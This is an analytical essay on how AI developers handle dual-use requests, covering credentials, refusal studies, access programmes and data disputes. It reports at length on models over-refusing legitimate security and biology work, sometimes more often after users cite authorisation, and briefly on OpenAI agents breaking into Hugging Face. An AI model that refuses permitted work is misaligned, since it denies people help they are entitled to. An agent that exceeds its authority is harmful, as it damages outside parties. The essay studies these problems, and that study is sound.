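OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its first version, published in May 2024, used the example of someone who says they own a small shop and asks about common shoplifting methods. It advised answering, even though the person might be a thief, and leaving any misuse to the enforcement of OpenAI's usage policies. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. That advice is mainly about avoiding misunderstandings, so it helps honest users more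 than it helps models detect lies.

An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An unsupported claim to own a server would seem to be such a premise. But OpenAI is wary of letting models judge people too freely. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, warns that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. It also presents the Model Spec as a target, so a given model may not yet behave as the Spec describes.

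The public is divided about which ambiguous requests a model should answer. Xu and colleagues surveyed 95 people about seven such requests, after explaining that refusing could turn away ordinary users and answering could help malicious ones.

| Request | Answer | Unsure | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers obtain personal information, to prevent leaks | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Common scams, to see whether the user's parents fell for one | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
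| Gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| How a burglar in the news did it, out of curiosity | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| How hackers in the news broke into a website | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| How somebody made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Names of pornographic websites, to block them for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

The parent with a protective reason got less support than the person who was just interested in the bomb. Respondents may have reacted more to the subject than to the purpose, or thought that the parent could install a filter instead. The survey can't settle this because it didn't include the same requests without the reasons. In the survey, 66.3% of respondents said that a model had refused a request they believed was legitimate.

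### What models assume about their users

To decide how to respond to everyone who might send a message, a model needs some idea of who they are. Models learn part of this from their training data, which can include news stories and company reports about how people use AI. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested whether such descriptions affect how models treat people.

The researchers began with 1,625 realistic situations, such as a researcher asking an AI to survey a field, and used them to generate four matched sets of about 12,000 articles, forum threads and other documents. In each set, users had a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, legitimately advancing themselves, or just completing the task. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on each set.

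They gave the copies benign, dual-use and malicious versions of requests, and asked what each user intended. The copy trained on stories of exploitation attributed bad intent to 78% of the benign requests and 99% of the dual-use ones. The other models did so for at most 2% and 23%, respectively.

In another experiment, the copies described people asking for personal advice. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate at a car dealership. The original model described somebody who felt unappreciated and wanted balance in the marriage, while the copy trained on exploitation described the user as treating the task "as a tool for emotional leverage".

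The suspicious copy was less helpful than the original model to honest users and more helpful to dishonest ones. On the researchers' scale of assistance, it scored 0.79 for benign requests, compared with 0.87 for the original, and 0.27 for malicious requests, compared with 0.03. The training also worsened its scores on tests of manipulative personality traits and general alignment. This may partly explain the results, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion.

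Training can also make a model too trusting. In one game, the model could send up to $10 to another player in the hope of getting some back. The copy trained on stories of helpful users sent an average of $4.30 to a person who had exploited others ten times. The copy trained on exploitation sent such a person only 8 cents, but it sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so it distrusted people rather than bad odds.

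When exploitation documents made up just 1% of the training text, the model's answers agreed with their description of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. These models were deliberately altered, and some details of the trust game differed on a second model, OLMo. But the main results held for both, which is a reason for developers to check their own models for assumptions about users.

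A model with a bad starting assumption can reach the wrong conclusion even when it is given good evidence. Suppose a model believes that 78 of every 100 people asking for help with an exploit are criminals, when the true figure is 2. After seeing a letter that multiplies the odds of honesty by 30, the model would still estimate a 10.6% chance of misuse, far above the 1% threshold. It would therefore refuse the 588 honest people who had supplied what the developer asked for.

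### Credentials and proof of control

A developer can have other software verify facts about the user instead of relying on the model's impressions. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that most safety systems infer the context of a request from its text, which the user could have made up. The paper proposes sorting a model's answers by risk and requiring verified credentials for the riskier ones, but it does not test this design.

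In the simplest version, users need no verification for everyday questions and general programming. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, they need an email address at an institution's domain and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. If an answer clearly falls into one of these categories and the user is unverified, the system refuses and explains which credential would be enough. It allows borderline answers, with extra logging and a later review. It refuses clearly harmful requests whatever credentials the user has.

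Developers still need a way to recognise which answers are risky. A separate classifier can do this, but if it is much less capable than the main model, it may miss things the main model understands. Wybitul suggests building the detector into the model. During training, a small module would learn only from examples in a risky field such as advanced virology, and a gate would learn to switch the module on when an answer needed that knowledge. Software outside the model would check the user's credentials whenever the gate switched the module on. Nobody has yet shown that this works in large models.

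Digital signatures can make credentials hard to forge. A university could issue a file stating that the holder works in its virology laboratory until a certain date, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the university's public key, and the check fails if even one letter of the file has changed. A user could type "credential verified" into a chat without having a credential, so ordinary software should check the signature and pass the result to the model through a channel that users can't write to.

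A developer can check that a user controls a server by asking them to place a code on it, but an attacker who has already broken in can do this too. Asking the user to put the code in the settings for the server's domain name is somewhat safer, because an intruder on the server may not have access to the domain account.

Neither method establishes what the user will do next. A credential can show that somebody is a virologist, and a code can show that somebody controls a machine. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, its Daybreak tiers are for "explicitly authorized engagements", but an authorisation is an agreement between two other parties, and the model can't see it unless somebody supplies it. Criminals can also steal credentials or borrow them from a friend. If they steal a testing firm's whole account, they may get both its letters and its keys, so a developer shouldn't treat the two as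 independent evidence.

Tschantz and colleagues found the same weakness in older database systems that matched the purpose of a person's job to the purpose of a record. A doctor may open medical records for treatment, but the system can't stop the doctor from reading a neighbour's record out of curiosity. Because a delay in an emergency could kill somebody, some hospitals let doctors open any record and look for abuses afterwards.

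Irregular recommends requiring verification only above a certain level of technical difficulty. Material from an undergraduate course is easy to find elsewhere, so withholding it prevents little harm. Expert techniques are harder to find, and most of the people who need them work for known organisations that can pass a check. The date a flaw was published also matters, and the model can check it without trusting the user. A script that exploits a flaw published yesterday is more dangerous than one for a flaw that most owners fixed years ago.

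### Comparing behaviour with the claim

A developer doesn't have to make a final decision when somebody first asks for help. Irregular lists five responses to a risky request: allow it, allow it and monitor the user, allow it after verification, refuse it and monitor the user, or refuse it without monitoring. It also suggests granting provisional access and having staff review how the person uses it. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploits deserves more attention than one who has spent a year on defensive research.

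Models take a user's history into account. Kumar and colleagues showed their models five earlier requests from the same fictional user before each new one. Most of the models inferred bad intent in dual-use requests 26 to 29 percentage points more often after a history that suggested exploitation than after one that suggested kindness. The history made no difference to the copy trained on stories of exploitation. That copy already attributed bad intent to nearly every user, so a bad history could hardly raise the rate, but a good history didn't lower it either. In the money game, the copies still differed widely when told that the platform had verified a person's record.

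Five friendly requests are weak evidence of good character because an attacker can send them in a few minutes. A longer history is harder to fake, particularly if it includes work that takes skill and time, but an attacker might still buy an old account.

The developer can also compare a request with those of other people who claimed the same purpose. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for databases that flagged requests that differed too much from previous ones. They considered it practical but unreliable, since it could miss real violations and flag innocent requests. A developer using this method could wrongly flag the first penetration tester to examine a new kind of medical device, because the request would look unusual, and miss a criminal who copied an ordinary tester's routine.

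Comparing a user's requests with the purpose they claim is more precise. The judges in the whaling case did this when they asked whether the size of Japan's programme fitted its stated research aims. Suppose a security tester says that a client wants its website checked by Friday. Requests to rank the flaws, write a report and confirm the repairs fit that claim, but requests to copy the customer database to another country or keep a hidden way into the site after Friday do not.

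The developer should give very little weight to a user's request for a report, because an attacker can easily make the same request. It should give more weight to the user never asking for help to steal the data, because an attacker who wants to look honest has to give up that help. This check fails if the attacker takes the list of flaws and steals the data by hand or with another company's model, because the first developer's records of the attacker will then look exactly like its records of an honest tester.

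## Who is treated unfairly by each approach?

A developer that can't tell honest users from criminals who behave like them will turn some honest users away. A permitted-purpose rule mostly excludes honest people who can't document who they are or whose work nobody thought to list, while a prohibition enforced by filters excludes those whose requests resemble a criminal's.

### People without an institution

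An independent researcher who looks for software flaws can join only the lowest tier of Anthropic's or OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and Anthropic offers help with exploits only to organisations. A researcher with 20 years of experience and no employer may therefore get less help than a new recruit on a bank's testing team.

However, the organisation can be small. A testing firm needs only one recognised credential, so a lone researcher might qualify by registering a company and publishing a finding in its name. Without such a credential, a firm needs at least two certified testers, which excludes anyone who works alone.

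Developers have good reasons to prefer organisations. A bank has managers who might notice misuse and assets to lose in a lawsuit. But a one-person company has neither, so requiring users to have a company does little to secure those protections.

The rules for biology are stricter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, only approved organisations and labs can use the company's specialised biology models. The head of a lab must apply for the academic plan, so a doctoral student with a good project needs a supervisor's support. The plan is open only to labs at American universities, so a lab in Nairobi would need a business or enterprise agreement.

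This limit probably has more to do with cost than danger. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that since September the company has offered GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI evidently considers some foreign institutions safe enough, but it reserves the academic offer for American ones.

Nationality mattered much more in June, when the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models and the company withdrew them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that after about two weeks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations. A Canadian hospital was ineligible, even if it faced the same attackers as a hospital across the border. The government could presumably vet American organisations faster, and the restriction was temporary. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With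 Claude Science* reports that the United States later lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Anthropic prepared to restore global access. But even a temporary exclusion can harm organisations if attackers strike before it ends.

### Work that nobody listed

Even an applicant with excellent credentials may have a purpose that fits no permitted category. OpenAI allows approved organisations to use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work by authorised staff, so a rare-disease charity could not build it into a public tool, however carefully designed, that explains genetic research to families.

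Ordinary models remain available for much of this work, and developers do extend their lists. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme went from one level of access to three between July and October. But developers are more likely to add a category that many paying customers want than one that matters to a single charity.

The developer also decides what its categories mean. OpenAI's *Request access* form for the GPT-Rosalind preview listed "legitimate scientific research" as a condition, and OpenAI's staff judged who met it. A private company may normally choose its customers, and OpenAI would share the blame if an approved user caused an epidemic. But it also has commercial interests, so a researcher who wants to study weaknesses in OpenAI's products, or who works for a competitor, has some reason to doubt that the company will judge the application neutrally.

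An outside reviewer could help with this. Anthropic already reviews applications for its top cybersecurity tier together with the US government, which reduces the company's discretion but won't reassure a foreign applicant.

### The Daybreak data dispute

Applicants also give up privacy. They have to identify themselves and describe their work, and the developer usually keeps records of what they do. In autumn 2026, members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme protested over other ways the company might use those records.

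On 30 October, OpenAI emailed members that from 29 November it would train its models on sessions from personal accounts, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026). This would include members who had turned off the setting "improve the model for everyone". KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026) explains that members had to use a stronger form of account protection, which turned that setting off automatically. OpenAI was therefore proposing to override a privacy setting that its own security requirement had put in place. Business and enterprise customers were exempt.

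Members worried that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them, Johnson reports. A session might contain an unpublished flaw or a method that took months to develop. OpenAI promised a separate opt-out within hours. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at the company, later said the data was meant for preventing abuse, not for training on defenders' work. But the email had said more broadly that OpenAI would use the data "to improve our models", and gave stronger safeguards as one example.

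Some loss of privacy is hard to avoid, since a developer that keeps no records can't compare a user's behaviour with the purpose they claimed. Training new models on those records serves a different purpose. OpenAI could have kept the sessions to look for misuse without making them available for training, as it apparently intended to do for business customers. An independent tester would have had to find an opt-out, while a company's tester doing the same work would not. AI Founders concludes that users' protection depends on which plan they pay for.

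### People who resemble attackers

Filters work without information about a user's employer or nationality. Their mistakes mainly affect people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, such as security staff and microbiologists.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders. The study tested three models from 2024 and counted deflections and vague answers as refusals.

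The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. The rate also varied greatly between tasks:

| Defensive task or wording | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's settings against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |
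| Any request with a word such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Any request without such a word | 11.2% |

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had authorisation, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Perhaps students explained themselves mainly when asking for something sensitive. To check, the researchers retried the refused requests without the explanations, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be luck, because retrying only the refused requests could not have raised the rate. Still, an honest student had no reason to expect that mentioning authorisation might make a refusal more likely.

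These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also sorted requests by wording and task rather than by sender, so the results can't show whether refusals are more common for particular nationalities or for people writing in a second language. Less fluent writers may find it harder to reword a refused request, but somebody would have to measure whether that makes a difference.

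In a more recent case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the agents' commands with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the providers' safeguards blocked this work because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

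AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme by 21 July. That was a quick remedy for a well-known company that OpenAI's own agents had attacked. A small hospital would probably have to apply in the ordinary way. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days, which is slow during a break-in, even if it is fast for paperwork. Organisations that might need this help should therefore apply in advance.

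### Two cases from autumn 2026

In November, a software engineer asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for simple security flaws in their own project. The tool found one that took a single line to fix, and then the cybersecurity safeguards stopped the work. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that the engineer finished with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on servers in the EU.

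Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own, so the obstacle was the filter, not the policy. The engineer did not say which Claude model was involved, and limits may differ between models. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws without special approval.

The engineer's blog post collected more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News, which suggests that many readers found the complaint interesting or familiar. Its popularity doesn't measure how often such blocks happen, since people rarely post about security checks that go smoothly.

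Two months earlier, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick and a colleague, Bede Constantinides, had compared six models in nine runs on one laboratory question. They asked how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, which makes microbes' genetic material easier to find. According to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds and the other five models answered. Quick gave the older Opus 5 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did best with 85%. Kimi K3 cost 99 cents and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 5 cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5.

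Constantinides and Quick call this a "single example". Opus 5.5 had only one attempt, and even a model that refused just 5% of such questions could refuse on a single attempt. Quick wrote the question and marked the answers, so another expert might have ranked the models differently. The post also describes Claude's filters as erratic. An earlier model refused to explain what a "k-mer" (a short stretch of genetic sequence) is, but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses in the same week.

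Single cases like these show that a filter can block harmless work. To find out how often it does, a developer would have to review a random sample of blocked requests. Over-blocking can also be fixed. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology classifier's rules with expert advice before retraining the classifier in August.

### People who live under unjust rules

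Some people have good reasons to break a rule, such as a tenant facing a housing policy that discriminates against families or a journalist facing an authoritarian government's censors. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models take those reasons into account.

The researchers had an AI model write 1,290 requests for help in evading a rule. In about five out of six, there was a clear reason not to obey it:

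- whoever imposed the rule had no right to do so
- the rule itself was unjust or absurd
- somebody was applying a reasonable rule unfairly
- the user had a compelling reason for an exception

The remaining requests concerned fair and properly applied rules. The researchers sent all of them to 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another AI model classified the answers, and on a sample of 200 it agreed closely with human reviewers about whether an answer helped.

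The models helped with 24.6% of the requests to evade a bad rule and 4.2% of the requests to evade a good one. More than half of the requests involved potentially dangerous knowledge, but the models also refused 59.6% of those that didn't. The answers discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed in 57.5% of the cases about bad rules, and the models often refused even after acknowledging the problem with the rule.

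A model that refuses less often can also help more people evade good rules. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests to evade bad rules, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade good ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests to evade bad rules.

The figure of roughly 75% refusals probably overstates the unfairness. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it offered sympathy and suggested a complaint or a lawyer but did not explain how to break the rule. That would be good advice for many tenants, but it is much less useful to the journalist, who may have no independent court to complain to.

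A model also has only the user's account of the rule. The researchers knew which rules were unjust because they had designed the cases, but a real user can leave out the other side of the story. A model could therefore consider what would happen if the story were false. It could help a tenant keep a cat that the lease forbids, since a lie would do little damage, but if a factory owner wants to evade a safety inspection that the owner calls corrupt, a lie could get workers killed.

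### Appeals, free seats and subsidies

The simplest remedy for a wrongful rejection is an appeal, but AI developers offer little that resembles one. Anthropic's July programme rules had an "Appeals" section, in which the company admitted mistakes and suggested that users check whether they had signed in to the right organisation. The October rules let a rejected applicant apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. That helps somebody who forgot a document much more than somebody who thinks the reviewer misjudged the evidence, because the rules don't guarantee a different reviewer or a detailed explanation.

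Developers have done more about cost. The table compares four schemes.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What it provides | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers in seven fields, with a relevant publication in the past three years | Three free seats for up to a year | None announced |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Heads of academic or non-profit research groups | Free standard seats for a year | None for biology and chemistry researchers, who stay on Opus models |
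| Rosalind Academic Plan | Heads of labs at American universities | Free seats, but no access for the lab's own software | Access to specialised biology models |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Essential services and other defenders with few resources, starting in the United States | Subsidised access, training and technical help | Relaxed for approved cybersecurity work |

The first two schemes mainly save researchers money. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers 10,000 seats worldwide, with the possibility of more. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* limits the discount to a certain number of groups.

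Demand is much higher than 10,000 seats. By August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications requesting up to 65,000 seats in its own academic scheme, and was putting new applicants on a waiting list, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). The seven fields in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* include physics and engineering but not history or economics. A historian who wants to transcribe old letters would therefore have to pay, even though the work poses little danger.

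The largest commitment is for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which OpenAI aimed for recipients to use within six months. The scheme gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and the people who maintain open-source software. OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

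OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy scheme is a serious answer to the objection that only rich organisations can use the best tools. A small water company may lack the staff to use even a free model, so OpenAI is also testing hands-on training through a network that serves local governments. The scheme has commercial value too, since organisations that come to depend on subsidised tools may later pay for them. Much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, which presumably costs the company less to provide than it would charge.

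OpenAI said 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had Daybreak access when it made the announcement, but not how many applicants it had rejected or how many of the 2,000 were small or foreign. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the subsidy is correcting an imbalance or how large the imbalance was.

### Do open-weight models make exclusion pointless?

The engineer, the microbiologists and Hugging Face all found open-weight models that would do the work, but attackers can use the same models. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) argues that open models made defence easier in the Hugging Face incident, while safeguards got in the way. Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, would still have models refuse clearly criminal requests, but he compares AI to a hammer, whose effects depend more on responsible use than on how it was made.

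The error-cost formula supports part of this argument. If an attacker can get equally good help from a free model, the developer's help adds almost no harm, and a refusal mostly hurts honest users who obey the rules. The developer should then stop blocking that kind of work.

The argument fails for work that open models can't do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a test that American and British government institutes ran in July on 41 hacking tasks. The open-weight Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. So at that time, safeguards on a closed model withheld a capability that an attacker could not get from Kimi K3.

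The gap may have narrowed since. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) put it close to the American models. Closed models have improved too, so a gap may remain even as open models gain abilities that were restricted last year.

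jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* treats restricted access as a way to gain time. On this view, programmes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak let defenders repair software before cheap models with the same abilities reach everyone. This is the best answer to the claim that exclusion is pointless, but it also strengthens the case for admitting small organisations. A delay does nothing for a hospital that spends it on a waiting list.

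### Risk and status

Unequal access can be fair. A developer has good grounds to treat two people differently if one is much more likely to cause harm, or could cause much more of it. It has weaker grounds if they differ only in wealth, nationality or job title.

Suppose 1,000 independent researchers ask for help with exploits, and 15 of them are criminals. The 1.5% chance of misuse is above the 1% threshold from the earlier example of a serious flaw, so the developer might refuse everyone without an employer. Now suppose the developer checks who has a public record of reporting flaws responsibly.

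| Independent researchers | Honest | Criminals | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a record | 394 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Without a record | 591 | 13 | 2.2% |
| All | 985 | 15 | 1.5% |

With these invented figures, the 394 honest researchers with a record are safe enough to help. A rule that requires an employer would exclude them because of their status. Requiring a record instead would admit them because their risk is low, but it would still turn away 591 honest people, many of them beginners, who can build up a record.

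Several existing conditions do relate to risk. A login that resists fake sign-in pages makes any account harder to steal, and anyone can adopt one. Restricting an academic plan to American universities is much harder to justify on safety grounds when the same company sells the same models abroad. Requiring a business to have been registered for a year falls between the two, because it makes expulsion harder for a dishonest firm to recover from but also delays an honest new one.

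Companies have more freedom in choosing who gets a discount than in choosing whom to trust with access. A historian who doesn't qualify for a free subscription can still buy the same product, but a biologist who can't join an access programme may be unable to get the help at any price. The developer therefore owes the biologist a better reason for the exclusion.

For the most dangerous biology, there can be good reason to require researchers to belong to an institution. A good publication record can't bring the chance of misuse below the virus experiment's threshold of about 1 in 100,000. An institution can add supervision, secure laboratories and colleagues who might notice something wrong. A careful virologist who works alone loses out under such a rule, but mainly because nobody else is there to check the work.
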